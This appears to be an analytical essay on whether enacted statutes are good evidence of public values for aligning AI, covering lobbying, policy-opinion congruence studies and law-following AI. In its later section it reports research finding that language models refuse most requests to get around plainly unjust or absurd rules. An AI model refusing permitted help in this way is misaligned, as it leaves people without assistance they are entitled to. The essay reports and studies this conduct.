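All of these methods search written text for signs of influence. Bertrand and colleagues note that much lobbying aims to prevent change, and when it succeeds, researchers see no difference in policy. Statutes don't record this lobbying either, so a system that learns from them might treat the lack of change as evidence that people are indifferent to the problem or content with the law as it is.

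Drug compounding, in which pharmacies mix medicines themselves, is an example with deadly consequences. After a 2002 Supreme Court decision, lower courts disagreed about how much of the federal law on compounding still applied, and regulators often failed to enforce it. Sitaraman recounts that senators tried to reform the law in 2007 but gave up under heavy lobbying from the industry. A meningitis outbreak that began with drugs from a New England compounding center killed 32 people in the fall of 2012. The next year, senators of both parties worked out a new bill.

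It is likely that Americans had always wanted safe medicine and that few of them knew how weak the oversight of these pharmacies was, but someone who read the statutes in 2011 might have inferred that they were willing to accept it. The outbreak changed how much attention legislators and the public paid, and probably how strongly the industry could resist. It is unlikely to have changed anyone's view of whether contaminated injections are acceptable.

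In the earlier smoking ban example, the absence of a ban left a 20% chance that residents wanted one, or 40% if a company could block it half the time. Real bills usually face several obstacles. Suppose a lobby has a 30% chance of stopping a bill at each of four stages: the committee, the first chamber, the second chamber and the governor. A bill that would otherwise pass then survives with probability 0.7⁴, or about 24%. If, without the lobby, the bill would pass 80% of the time when most residents want it and 20% of the time when they don't, its absence from the law leaves a 46% chance that they want it. That chance was 50% before we looked at the law, so the missing statute provides almost no evidence of what residents want.

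As with the smoking ban, the lobby's opposition doesn't weaken the evidence from a bill that passes. A system that treats a missing law as being as informative as an enacted one will therefore tend to favor whoever benefits from the current law. This bias can be large even if no lobby wrote any part of the statutes.

But most missing laws have more ordinary explanations. Usually nobody proposed one, or the legislature ran out of time. Sponsors also introduce some bills that they know won't pass. Sitaraman describes "message bills," which members introduce to make a political statement, and others meant to satisfy an interest group. The failure of such a bill isn't evidence that anyone blocked it. Organized groups also lose, as the asbestos act's supporters did twice in Colorado. Colorado's legislators considered the policy and rejected it, but the state's statutes look the same on this point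 as those of a state where nobody introduced the act.

### Comparing the United States with the European Union

McKay (2022), in *Identifying the Hidden Influence of Lobbyists in Public Policymaking*, describes Congress as more open to outside lobbying than any other legislature in the world. If she is right, the American evidence may exaggerate how much organized groups shape statutes elsewhere. But this is hard to check because many other places have worse records than the United States. American lobbyists have to report their clients, payments and the topics they lobby on, though not what they ask for. In the European Union, according to Slobozhan and colleagues, very little information exists about which laws lobbyists target.

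They suggest adapting their American classifier to European law with a small hand-labeled sample. The adapted classifier would probably be good at finding European laws on energy and finance, since those subjects attract lobbyists in Congress, but it couldn't show whether lobbyists in Brussels had got what they wanted. Anyone comparing the two systems using existing records would find much more lobbying behind American law, and couldn't tell how much of the difference was due to better American disclosure.

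## Whether enacted law follows public opinion

This lobbying would do little damage to Nay's argument if statutes still matched what citizens think. Nay expects them to match because, in McAdams's account, legislators risk their jobs by defying or misjudging public opinion. Political scientists have studied how large that risk is and have also compared laws with opinion directly.

### The risk of losing office

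State legislators seem to face little risk of being voted out. Steven Rogers, a political scientist at St. Louis University, studied elections in single-member districts from 2001 to 2020. In the Niskanen Center's *Can state politicians be held accountable to the public?* (2023), an interview about his book, he reports that about 35% of state legislators faced no challenger in either the primary or the general election. About 2% typically lost a primary, and 6% to 10% lost a general election. By comparison, about 90% of US House incumbents face a major-party opponent.

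Rare defeats don't prove that legislators can safely ignore voters, because legislators may keep their seats by doing what voters want. Rogers's figures on what voters know are stronger evidence. About 11% could recall the name of their state representative, and 75% couldn't name anything their legislator had done. An opponent or a newspaper could tell them, but many legislators have no opponent, and the number of reporters covering state government has fallen by over a third since 2000. Voters slightly penalize extreme voting records in general elections, but primary voters reward them. Legislators seem to know how little attention they get. In a survey by other researchers that Rogers cites, only 15% of legislators thought voters knew whom to blame for policies the voters disliked.

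### Whose views predict federal policy

The best-known comparison of policy with public opinion concerns the federal government. The political scientist Martin Gilens collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed policy changes. For each proposal, he estimated support among people at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of income, recorded the positions of 43 prominent interest groups, and checked whether the change happened within four years. In 2014, he and Benjamin Page put average citizens (the 50th percentile), affluent citizens (the 90th) and interest groups into one statistical model. They concluded that the affluent and business groups had strong influence, while average citizens had "little or no independent influence."

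Gilens had reached a similar result in a 2012 book by a simpler method. He kept only the 723 questions on which support among the rich and the poor differed by more than 10 percentage points. Enns (2026) reproduces his estimates in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*. By these estimates, when support among the rich rises from 20% to 80%, the chance of a policy change rises from about 20% to 47%. The same rise in support among the poor raises the chance only from 34% to 35%. If these estimates are right, Nay's premise fails for the poor wherever they disagree with the rich.

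Critics soon questioned whether the data could show this. Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, stressed that Gilens and Page were making a causal claim even though the average and the wealthy mostly want the same things. According to Nese's (2015) summary, Bashir showed that Gilens and Page's test tends to greatly underestimate the influence of people at the 50th percentile. Gilens and Page published a reply. Support at the 50th and 90th percentiles has a correlation of 0.94, so there is very little basis for using a model to determine which group the government is following.

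Peter Enns, a political scientist at Cornell, found a different flaw in the simpler method. Policies that the affluent like more than the poor do are more likely to pass. They also tend to have less support among the poor, because of how Gilens selected them. Suppose policies that the affluent like more pass 35% of the time when 30% of the poor support them and 45% of the time when 50% do, while policies that the poor like more pass 25% of the time at 50% support and 35% at 70%. Within each set, policies pass more often when more of the poor support them. But if each set has the same number of policies at 50% support, combining them gives a pass rate of 35% at every level, and the poor appear to have no influence, an effect known as Simpson's paradox.

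Enns simulated 1,000 datasets in which the rich and the poor had equal influence, to see whether the different pass rates could explain the published result. Gilens's method gave a typical estimate of −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent, almost the same as the 0.02 and 0.46 from the real data. When Enns allowed for the different pass rates, the estimates from the real data became 0.33 for the poor and 0.31 for the affluent.

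That doesn't show that the two groups have equal influence. In further simulations, Enns made policy follow only one group, and the corrected method still estimated that both had influence. He concludes that these data can't show which income group the government responds to.

The difference in pass rates still needs explaining. Enns's estimates imply that a policy supported by half of the affluent has a 38% chance of adoption if the poor support it less than the affluent do, and a 24% chance if the poor support it more. In a 2026 exchange on his blog, titled *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires…”*, the statistician Andrew Gelman told Enns that this sounded close to what most people had already taken from Gilens. Enns replied that the mechanism was different and might not give the affluent an advantage. In 1986, for instance, 17% of the affluent and 6% of the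 poor supported a $700 million cut to Medicare. A better chance of passing that cut would not clearly benefit the affluent, since most of them opposed it.

Robert Erikson, another political scientist, had suggested in 2015 that policies favored by the poor face a harder political environment. Enns takes this environment to include organized interests, the very rich and politicians' own views. Families at the 90th percentile of income earned about $155,000 in 2022, roughly what two public school teachers earn in Bakersfield, California, so they are distinct from all of these. Part of what looked like the influence of the affluent may therefore be the influence of lobbies that happened to agree with them.

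Enns's own model drops the income groups and compares the whole public with interest groups, whose positions are more distinct. Its estimates are 3.11 for the public and 2.37 for business groups, a difference that is not statistically significant. With the other measures at the midpoint of their scales, moving the public from least to most supportive raises the chance of a policy change from about 11% to 74%. Moving business groups across their full scale raises it from about 15% to 66%. These are correlations, and Enns says nobody can know whether this is the true model. But even on this fairly hopeful account, a new federal policy is evidence of what business wanted as well as what the public wanted.

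### When the majority wins by coincidence

A majority sometimes gets the policy it wants because more influential people want it too, which political scientists call coincidental representation. If the middle and the affluent agree on 90 of 100 questions and the government listens only to the affluent, the middle still gets what it wants on at least 90. Gilens and Page never claimed that average citizens usually lose. In *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”* (Gilens 2015), a reply to an earlier article by Enns, Gilens quotes his and Page's description of ordinary citizens as "coincident beneficiaries rather than causes of the victory." Enns answered in *Reconsidering the Middle* (2015) that policy matches the wishes of ordinary Americans almost as often as those of the affluent even when the two disagree.

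The difference between causing a policy and merely liking it is fundamental to a theory of democracy. It matters less for Nay, who wants to infer citizens' values from statutes, because a statute can reflect those values even if they didn't cause it. If the middle and the affluent agree on 90 questions out of 100, someone who reads the laws as the middle's views will be right at least 90% of the time, whichever of the two groups legislators followed.

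In the extreme case, where only the affluent influence the law, the reader is wrong on all of the other ten, always in the same direction, and can't tell from the text of the laws which ten they are. The laws match public opinion on the rest only because the two groups happen to agree, so the match ends when their views diverge.

However, Enns cites several studies that found similar responsiveness to different income groups, including one by Branham, Soroka and Wlezien from 2017. Another, by Brunner, Ross and Washington, compared California legislators' votes on 77 issues with how the state's poorest and richest neighborhoods had voted on the same proposals, and did not find that people with lower incomes were less well represented.

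### How often state law matches majority opinion

A more direct way to test Nay's premise is to set influence aside and measure how often a state's law is the one most of its people want, which researchers call policy congruence. John Matsusaka, who studies direct democracy at the University of Southern California, examined 10 high-profile issues in all 50 states and found that 59% of the 500 policies matched majority opinion, compared with the 50% expected from coin flips. In 2012, Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips found that laws on 39 policies matched majority opinion no more than half the time, which they called a "democratic deficit."

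The largest study so far is *Dynamic Democracy* (Caughey and Warshaw 2022), which covers 72 policies between 1936 and 2020. Its average is also 59%. The following table shows a few of the policies. A state-year is one state in one year.

| Policy | Years covered | Average public support | Share of state-years with the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory car insurance | 1938–2020 | 91% | 48% |
| Sex discrimination laws | 1974–2020 | 84% | 87% |
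| Background checks for guns | 1959–2020 | 81% | 24% |
| English as official language | 1995–2020 | 77% | 55% |
| Limits on pain-and-suffering awards | 1975–2015 | 70% | 30% |
| Ban on interracial marriage | 1964–1967 | 55% | 35% |
| Alcohol prohibition | 1936–2020 | 23% | 2% |

Most of the mismatches seem to be popular laws that states don't have. Only two of the 14 policies with average support below 50% were in force in most state-years: abortion bans before *Roe v. Wade* and sanctuary policies for immigrants. About half of the policies with majority support were missing in most state-years. National averages hide differences between states, and the count depends on which side of a question one calls the policy. Still, this suggests that an enacted statute is much better evidence of majority support than a missing one is of majority opposition, as one would expect if blocking a bill is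 easier than passing one.

A newer study measures public opinion with referendums instead of polls. In some states, citizens who collect enough signatures can force a public vote on whether to keep a law that the legislature has passed. Matsusaka's 2024 draft describes 32 such laws in nine states and 4,094 votes that legislators cast on them. Matsusaka (2025), the published version, finds that legislators voted with majority opinion 66% of the time. The public and the legislators voted on the same text, so a badly worded poll question can't explain the disagreements. But people rarely collect signatures against uncontroversial laws, so agreement on ordinary laws could well be higher.

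Nay describes legislation as "largely reflective of citizen beliefs," but whether 59% or 66% justifies that description depends on how closely one expects law to match opinion. Both figures are better than chance, but even at 66%, legislation would not be a very useful guide to what the public wants on a given issue, because it would be wrong about a third of the time.

### How law can follow opinion and still disagree with it

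Political scientists also have a more encouraging measure, called responsiveness. They fit a line,

policy = α + β × opinion,

where β is how much policy changes as opinion changes. As Matsusaka explains in another 2025 paper, β would be zero if legislators ignored citizens. Studies of the states generally find that it is well above zero.

Responsiveness can be high even when laws often differ from what majorities want. Suppose that support for a law is 45%, 55%, 60%, 70% and 75% in five states, and that a bill needs about 65% support to get past committees, both chambers and the governor. Only the two states with the most support enact it, so responsiveness is high. But in two of the other three, a majority wants the law and doesn't get it, so law matches majority opinion in only three of the five states. Congruence can also be high without responsiveness. Every state had vaccination mandates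 from 2016 to 2020, and support averaged 83%. Congruence was presumably very high, but β was zero because the law didn't vary.

Devin Caughey and Christopher Warshaw find that state policy mostly responds slowly to public opinion. If a state's public becomes permanently one unit more conservative on their scale, economic policy moves 0.08 units in the next year and 0.31 in the long run, so only about a quarter of the effect comes in the first year. When an issue first reaches the political agenda, law matches majority opinion in only 40% of cases, compared with 70% after three decades. States adopted Medicaid expansion, which extended public health insurance to more low-income people, faster than most policies. It had majority support in every state, and the share of states that had adopted it rose from 52% in 2014 to 76% in 2021. Wisconsin's legislature was still refusing to adopt it, although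 82% of the state's residents supported it by 2020.

This delay is awkward for Nay, who rejects surveys partly because they go out of date and whose abstract calls public law an "up-to-date knowledge base of democratically endorsed values." On new issues, the law matches majority opinion only 40% of the time, so someone who knew only the law would do better to guess that the majority wanted the opposite. The timing of polls exaggerates the mismatch somewhat, because pollsters often start asking about an issue when people have begun to object to the existing law. They also stop asking once an issue is settled, as they did with women's right to serve on juries, so the data omit many cases where law and opinion agree. But pollsters also favor prominent issues, on which governments may be more responsive. Caughey and Warshaw think the net effect of these biases is hard to judge.

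Caughey and Warshaw's work also contains the best evidence for McAdams's premise. Changes in which party holds power account for at most about a quarter of the public's influence on policy, and policy responds about as much in years that don't follow an election. They infer that incumbents who want to be reelected adapt to shifts in opinion. That is hard to reconcile with Rogers's finding that few incumbents have much to fear from elections. Perhaps legislators overestimate the danger, or perhaps their own views shift along with their neighbors', in which case they would follow opinion even without a threat. Nay could accept either explanation, since statutes eventually track public opinion in both cases.

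An earlier article, Caughey and Warshaw's *Policy Preferences and Policy Change*, found that campaign finance regulations did not seem to affect responsiveness. This is some evidence that campaign money isn't the main reason for the delay. It is little evidence about model bills or free research for legislators, which contribution limits don't restrict.

### Preferences and moral judgments

Even if law matched public opinion perfectly, that wouldn't show that statutes record what a society judges right. Pollsters usually ask whether people favor a policy, not why. Someone may favor a state lottery because she enjoys buying tickets, and most of the 91% who support mandatory car insurance may simply want the other driver to be able to pay. These are preferences. A moral judgment is a belief about what is right, and it can conflict with what a person wants. A homeowner might want a zoning rule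 that keeps apartments off his street but also think the rule is unfair to people who need somewhere to live. Legislators who enacted the rule would be giving him what he wants despite his moral judgment against it.

Sometimes a law matches a moral judgment that the public really holds but that is terrible. Public support for bans on interracial marriage averaged 55% in the mid-1960s. In a study of congruence, a state with such a ban and majority support for it counts as a democratic success. It also supports Nay's premise that statutes reflect citizens' attitudes.

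On most provisions, the public has neither a preference nor a judgment. Rogers found that fewer than 60% of Americans knew whether their state required background checks for guns, one of the most argued-over subjects in the country. Most provisions get far less attention. Caughey and Warshaw's study covers only 72 policies, while the states enacted about 170,000 laws between 2010 and 2018. For nearly all of those laws, there is no majority opinion to compare against, so the rate of agreement is undefined rather than low.

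### The kinds of law where the premise is strongest

Nay's premise looks strongest for well-known prohibitions that almost every state has and hardly anyone wants to repeal. Laws against sex discrimination, for example, had 84% support and were in force in 87% of state-years. The moral idea behind them is easy to recognize, and they have lasted long enough for law and opinion to converge, whichever moved first. Even here, the support is for the basic rule, not for every exception and filing deadline.

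Public attention makes a difference because voters can punish legislators for unpopular laws they notice, and opponents can campaign on those laws. Lax and Phillips found that state law was more likely to respond to opinion, and to match it, on more prominent issues. *Democratic deficit on salient issues* confirms with newer data that there is a gap between policy and public opinion, but finds some improvement on seven prominent health and immigration policies. States were more likely to bring a policy into line with opinion when the majority was large.

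The premise is weakest for technical provisions that greatly benefit a few companies and get almost no public attention, such as Citigroup's two paragraphs on derivatives or the asbestos act. Voters are very unlikely to remove a legislator over provisions like these.

But the public may also support a law that benefits companies. Limits on what juries can award for pain and suffering help companies and insurers, yet they were in force in only 30% of state-years, although average public support was 70%. The poll answers may be shallow, since few respondents will have imagined being the injured person, but they are still a reason not to assume that every industry-backed statute departs from public opinion.

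A missing poll isn't a reliable sign of a weak case either. Pollsters don't ask whether murder should be illegal, because everyone knows the answer, and they don't ask about asbestos trusts, because hardly anyone would have an opinion. Telling which reason applies to a statute takes other evidence, such as whether nearly every state has had the rule for generations and whether an ordinary person could say what it forbids.

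## What an AI system takes from a lobbied statute

The Asbestos Transparency Act is about as weak a record of public values as an enacted statute can be, but how much that matters depends on how an AI system uses the act. Suppose a man with mesothelioma, in one of the 12 states that enacted it, asks an AI assistant about his claim. The act could have affected the assistant during pretraining, or through principles the developer drew from statutes. The assistant could also look up the act, either to obey it or to find out what people in the state think is fair.

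### Pretraining

In pretraining, the model behind the assistant picks up wording and framing from the act and from other writing about it. If the man asks what the act does, the assistant might answer that it makes asbestos claims more transparent, as the act's supporters would, or that it delays dying people's lawsuits, as its critics would.

The answer he gets probably depends on how much people have written on each side. Journalists, professors and activists have published a lot about "Stand Your Ground" laws, so a model learns the criticism along with the statutes. Asbestos trusts get far less attention, and much of the writing on them presumably comes from law firms, insurers and trade associations. So criticism offsets a lobby's framing least on the obscure provisions where Nay's premise is already weakest.

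Any one statute must have a small effect on a model, because it is a few pages in training data of trillions of words. The effect would grow if developers repeated legal texts during pretraining, an option that Kolt and colleagues list. If developers repeated the statutes but not the articles that criticize them, the training data would also become more one-sided.

### Principles drawn from statutes

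A developer can also turn a statute into a principle and train the system to follow it. Kolt and colleagues suggest that legal texts could supply more detailed principles for the specifications that developers write. If a developer gave a language model the asbestos statutes and asked for the principle behind them, a reasonable answer would be that injured people should seek money from compensation funds before they sue. Further training would then reward answers that fit this principle.

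The principle keeps the act's balance between a patient's time and a company's money but drops the act's limits. The act covers only asbestos claims in 12 states. A system trained on the principle might tell a patient in a state without the act to go to the trusts first, although no law there requires it and waiting could cost his family a lot of money. Because the advice would sound like common sense, the patient would have no reason to suspect that it came from other states' statutes or from a model bill.

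What the system takes from the statutes depends largely on how general the principle is. Another developer might read the same statutes and conclude that nobody should collect twice for the same loss. Most people would probably accept that rule, and it doesn't settle who should wait. Choosing between the two principles is the kind of moral decision Nay hoped to spare developers.

Training on principles can also spread distorted weights. If a developer trained an assistant with the 2-to-1 ratio from the textile example, which favored owners over shoppers, it could affect the assistant's answers about any conflict between a company and its customers, even outside textiles.

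### Obedience without agreement

A system that only obeys the act takes much less from it. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue in detail for this kind of obedience. They expect companies to build AI agents that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer. They argue that such an agent should be loyal to the person it works for but refuse to break the law for that person. The law is a side constraint that limits how the agent pursues its user's goals without replacing them. Without this constraint, the agent would be an "AI henchman," willing to commit crimes for its owner. More than forty scholars discussed the proposal at a workshop in August 2025, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026).

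A law-following assistant would act in the interest of the man with mesothelioma. It would send him to the trusts first, as the act requires, but it wouldn't have to call that fair. It could draft all of his trust claims in an afternoon, help him find a lawyer, and help him write to his legislator asking for the act's repeal. The act may still delay him by months, as it would if he used a human lawyer, but the assistant wouldn't apply the act's priorities to anything else.

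O'Keefe and colleagues consider law a more legitimate constraint than values chosen by a developer. They recall that in early 2024 Google's Gemini produced racially diverse pictures of German soldiers from 1943, and critics accused the company of building its employees' politics into the product. In a republic, they argue, law has "the greatest legitimacy of any single source or repository of values." They cite a dissent by Justice Neil Gorsuch, who wrote that the framers of the US Constitution divided the legislature so that a new law would need approval from a supermajority of the people's representatives. They conclude that this makes new laws "the product of widespread social consensus."

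That is too strong for many lobbied provisions, such as Citigroup's wording on derivatives, which became law inside a large spending act.

But the proposal doesn't depend on consensus. O'Keefe and colleagues themselves quote Nay's concession about political power in a footnote. Somebody's rules have to constrain the agent, so law only has to be a better constraint than the alternatives, as in Kolt and colleagues' argument from legitimacy.

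O'Keefe and colleagues also focus on high-stakes work, especially in government, rather than demanding that AI systems obey every rule in every setting. Their examples of the laws that matter most are core parts of constitutional and criminal law. Lobbies presumably have less influence over the law of murder and theft than over the rules for asbestos trusts. If so, the laws that are most important for AI systems to obey are among those that lobbying distorts least.

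Current models obey rules unevenly, and a rule's wording affects whether they comply. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant and choose a supplier of toner cartridges. Suppliers with an environmental certificate cost nearly twice as much as the others. When the instructions said that a state regulation "requires" certified suppliers and mentioned no fine, ten of the models chose a certified supplier every time. When the instructions said only that the state had enacted an environmental regulation covering such purchases, compliance ranged from 19% to 100%.

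The neutral sentence that Okamoto and colleagues quote doesn't say what the regulation requires, which may explain part of the drop. But they also found that compliance collapsed in two of the models when the verb changed from "expects" to "recommends." A lobby that drafts a bill chooses its verbs, so it may gain some control over how reliably AI agents obey the resulting law.

Models can also defer too much to rules. For *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) used a language model to generate 1,290 requests for help evading a rule, then tested them on 18 versions of models from seven families. Most of the rules were plainly unjust or absurd, came from someone with no right to impose them, or deserved an exception. The models still declined 75.4% of requests to evade these rules, compared with about 96% of requests to evade sound ones. Some requests called for dangerous knowledge,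 but the models also declined 59.6% of those that didn't.

The rules in these tests came from landlords, employers and families as well as governments, so the results aren't specifically about statutes. Pattison and colleagues also left out cases in which a reasonable person could defend the rule, so they would have excluded the asbestos act. But the models mostly refused to help people get around rules, whether sound or plainly defective, so they would probably also refuse to help the man get around the act.

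In more than half of the refusals that involved defective rules, the model had reasoned about whether the rule deserved obedience, so a model can doubt a rule and still enforce it. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) describes the opposite gap, in which models call an action wrong when asked as observers and then take it when placed in the situation themselves. A model's behavior is thus a poor guide to what it would call right, and researchers who want to know whether a lobbied statute has changed a system's moral views have to ask it about cases that the statute doesn't cover.

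### Statutes consulted as evidence

The full risk arises when a system reads the act to learn what people value. Suppose the man also applies to a hardship fund that his former union runs, and its manager asks the assistant whether it would be fair to withhold his payment until the asbestos trusts have paid. No statute covers this. An assistant that treats statutes as evidence of people's values might find the act in the state's code and answer that people there expect claimants to seek other money first. If the fund then makes him wait, a priority that the act's backers helped write into law has harmed him a second time, even though they never contacted the fund and gain nothing from the delay.

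The way a system uses the law also matters for Kolt and colleagues' unanswered question about a tax law that benefits a few people at most people's expense. There is a reasonable case for obeying such a law until someone repeals it, but hardly any for drawing values from it. An assistant can apply the law when preparing tax returns, and each taxpayer will owe what a human accountant would have calculated. If the assistant also reads the law for values, it might learn that most people's money matters less and apply that lesson to rents or hospital bills.

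They also raise a harder case, a tax law that mainly harms a minority with too little political power to challenge it. The majority may approve of the law, in which case it is accurate evidence of what most citizens believe and, judged against present opinion, need not import any lobby's preferences. A system that learned from it would still learn to treat the minority unfairly. Correcting for lobbying wouldn't help, because the fault lies in the majority's opinion.

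### Twelve copies of one act

An assistant that searches for how states treat asbestos claimants will find the act 12 times. Using the smoking ban's figures, suppose a legislature would enact the act with probability 0.8 if most Americans favored it and 0.2 if most opposed it. One enactment then makes the odds 4 to 1 that most people favor it, assuming the two possibilities seemed equally likely at first. If the system treats the 12 enactments as independent, it multiplies the odds by 4 each time:

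4¹² ≈ 16.8 million to 1.

If the other 11 legislatures simply followed the first, the odds should stay at 4 to 1. The truth is probably in between, since each legislature did hold a vote. Suppose each later enactment is only 1.1 times as likely when most people favor the act as when they don't. The odds are then 4 × 1.1¹¹, or about 11 to 1, which is a 92% chance that most people favor the act. The formula for correlated evidence also discounts the later enactments. At a correlation of 0.2, the 12 legislatures would count as fewer than four independent ones.

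A collection of statutes also leaves out the states that didn't pass the act. Legislators introduced it in at least 32 states, so at least 20 had considered it without passing it when the 2019 investigation appeared. If the system counted each of those as an independent judgment against the act, using the same probabilities, the odds would be about 65,000 to 1 that most people oppose it. That would be a mistake too, because most bills fail for ordinary reasons. But the change in the odds shows how much the conclusion depends on which legislatures the system has data on and whether it treats their decisions as independent.

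Developers commonly remove nearly identical documents from pretraining data, which may leave only one or two versions of the act. Summaries of each state's version would often survive, because different people wrote them in different words. A model could then learn that 12 states made the same choice but not that they used the same text. Removing copies also creates a problem for a system that is supposed to obey the law. The man's assistant needs his own state's version, with its deadlines and exceptions, even if the other 11 are almost the same.

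### Whether models treat legality as a sign of rightness

Using statutes as evidence does the most damage if a system readily infers "it is right" from "the law requires it." People often keep the two apart. *Value Entanglement* (2026) includes human ratings of how moral statements are, on a scale from −10 to 10, and "I sheltered refugees in my home despite legal consequences" averaged 4.80. The paper's main finding is that some language models conflate different kinds of good. A model that conflates moral and grammatical goodness could plausibly conflate rightness and legality as well.

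Research on the inner workings of models suggests this confusion is possible but not inevitable. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) studied 14 open models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. They wrote pairs of short phrases that differ in one respect, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. They then looked for the attention heads (components that bring in information from earlier words) that change a model's moral verdict.

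The same heads were about equally important when the models judged manners, prudence, taste or the quality of evidence. With the word "morally" in the prompt, the heads' share of the effect was the same for moral and other judgments (a ratio of 1.00, with a 97.5% confidence interval from 0.92 to 1.07). Yet the models ranked the standard at stake first 81% to 92% of the time.

Liga and colleagues did not test judgments of legality. If those judgments depend on the same heads, a model could easily treat "unlawful" as one more kind of "bad," though it would probably also have the information to distinguish the two. The results come from fairly small models, and the largest current systems may work differently.

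Behavioral experiments don't suggest that models follow a fixed rule that legal means right. *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models* (2026) reports how models rate the wrongness of various acts when the user is, for example, a judge, lobbyist or debt collector. The largest drops below a model's average were all in GPT-4.1-mini's ratings of breaking the law. For that model, at least, the wrongness rating for lawbreaking depended a good deal on who seemed to be asking.

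There is some evidence on the other side. In *Judge AI*, Posner (2026) gave language models an experiment that earlier researchers had run with judges and law students, using a case based on a real one from the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. GPT-4o stuck closely to the law, more like the students than the judges. But GPT-4o is an old model, and a judge can apply a law strictly while thinking it unjust.

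A shift in a model's moral answers after it reads a statute would prove little without a comparison, because irrelevant text can also change those answers. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) reports that such text changed the probability of choosing an action in ambiguous dilemmas by about 10% to 21% on average.

Further training can also change a model's political opinions in unexpected ways. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes models trained to prefer the sports teams of either coastal or southern states. The researchers expected each model to drift toward its region's politics. The models' political opinions changed, but in no clear partisan direction, and their answers became somewhat less coherent.

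### An experiment on lobbied statutes

None of these experiments used lobbied statutes, and it seems that no published experiment has. Researchers could run one by training four copies of an open model on different texts. The first would get statutes that closely match lobbies' model bills. The second would get statutes of similar length and age on the same subjects, from legislatures that used no known outside draft. The third would get the lobbied statutes with the advantage reversed, so that an asbestos company, for example, would have to answer a patient's lawsuit before it could send him to a trust. The fourth would get unrelated text, to show how much extra training on any text changes the answers.

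The researchers would then ask every version about hundreds of disputes that no statute covers, like the one over the hardship fund, and count how often each favors the side that resembles the drafter. The gap between the first two versions would give a rough estimate of how much the models import the drafters' preferences. It would be rough because legislatures that write their own statutes are also lobbied. If the models learn from the content, the reversed statutes should shift the answers toward patients.

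The versions should also answer questions about what the law is. If training on the lobbied statutes improves those answers but leaves the answers about fairness unchanged, the model has learned the rules without adopting the values behind them. The researchers would need roughly 1,600 answers from each version to reliably detect a shift from 50% to 55%, and more if a model tends to answer similar disputes in the same way.

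Researchers could vary the experiment by including the asbestos act either once or in all 12 enacted versions, to see whether repetition strengthens its effect. They could also add a line naming the group that wrote the act, which might lead a capable model to trust it less.

### Why AI could make statutes more valuable to lobbies

If statutes shape what AI systems treat as fair, organized interests have more to gain from influencing their wording. Suppose a clause is worth $1 million to a trade association, and lobbying for it costs $150,000 and has a one in ten chance of success. The expected gain is $100,000, which is less than the cost, so the association doesn't lobby. Now suppose AI systems also apply the clause's priorities to disputes outside the statute, and this is worth another $1 million to the association. The expected gain rises to $200,000, which makes lobbying worth the cost.

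More lobbying would make statutes worse evidence. In the smoking-ban example, a lobby that succeeded half the time cut the chance that most residents favored the ban from 80% to 60%. If it succeeded three-quarters of the time, the chance would fall to 54%. A developer who had measured the reliability of older statutes and assumed it still held would trust the new ones too much. Kolt and colleagues raise a similar problem with tests of legal compliance, citing Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being good when people make it a target.

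Lobbies might take a particular interest in the statements of findings or purpose that often open a bill. These statements bind nobody, so opponents have little reason to fight them. But an AI system that draws values from statutes might learn more from a sentence declaring that businesses suffer from unfair lawsuits than from the clauses that follow it.

Using statutes only as commands would not remove the incentive. Kolt and colleagues note that lawmakers generally expect only partial enforcement, whereas AI systems could make nearly perfect compliance possible. O'Keefe and colleagues count wider enforcement of public law among the benefits of law-following AI. That is a benefit when the law is good, but a rule that a lobby wrote for its own advantage is worth more to the lobby if millions of AI agents follow it exactly than if people often ignore it. Changes in the law would also reach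 AI systems without further effort by the lobby, since legal alignment is supposed to keep up with new statutes.

AI companies have an especially direct interest in the statutes their models might be trained to follow. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act both refer to the risk that an AI model will do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Suppose a developer persuaded a legislature to weaken such a law and then trained its model to follow it. The developer would have lighter duties, its model would have a lower standard to meet, and the developer could truthfully say that the model obeyed democratically enacted rules.

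AI can also make lobbying cheaper. Nay (2023), in *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists*, had a model judge whether bills in Congress were relevant to particular companies. It was right 75.1% of the time, barely better than the 70.9% it would have scored by always answering no. Models have improved greatly since then, so this accuracy figure is mainly of historical interest.

Nay asked the model to write a letter on behalf of Alkermes, a drug company, about a bill to let Medicare negotiate drug prices. The first letter supported the bill without asking for changes that would clearly help the company. Nay then told the model to seek changes that would raise the company's profits and present them as serving broader purposes. The next letter asked that negotiators consider the cost of research, development and marketing, so that prices would be "fair and reasonable." If a legislator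 adopted that wording, the statute would express a company's interest in the language of fairness, and an AI system given only the text could easily mistake it for a public value.

Nay warns that companies have reasons to supervise such systems less and less, and that AI lobbying could gradually move law away from what citizens want. Law would then be a worse source of values for AI. He also thinks cheaper lobbying might help nonprofits and individual citizens more than rich organizations. In Grossman and Helpman's model, organizing more people reduces the extra weight of those already organized. But a drafting tool doesn't supply campaign donations, which Nay concedes are arguably more influential than anything his model did.

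Nay worries about policies that differ from what "traditional human-driven lobbying activities would have pursued," and repeats that legislation is currently "largely reflective of citizen beliefs." This treats existing corporate influence as mostly harmless and AI as the new source of distortion. But if a trade association's lobbyist and its AI system would draft the same clause, the resulting statute is equally poor evidence of what citizens believe, whichever of them drafts it.

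Kolt and colleagues worry about a more direct circle, in which AI systems help write the laws that govern AI systems. They compare it to regulatory capture and to "legal endogeneity," in which the people a law is supposed to control end up controlling it. This could happen even if the AI system had no aims of its own. A legislator with few staff might ask a model for a bill on asbestos trusts, and the model, having learned from the 12 enacted copies, might draft a thirteenth. If it passed, the next model would learn from all 13. And if legislators in 30 states used the same model to draft bills, their statutes would share a source even if no lobby had written a model bill.

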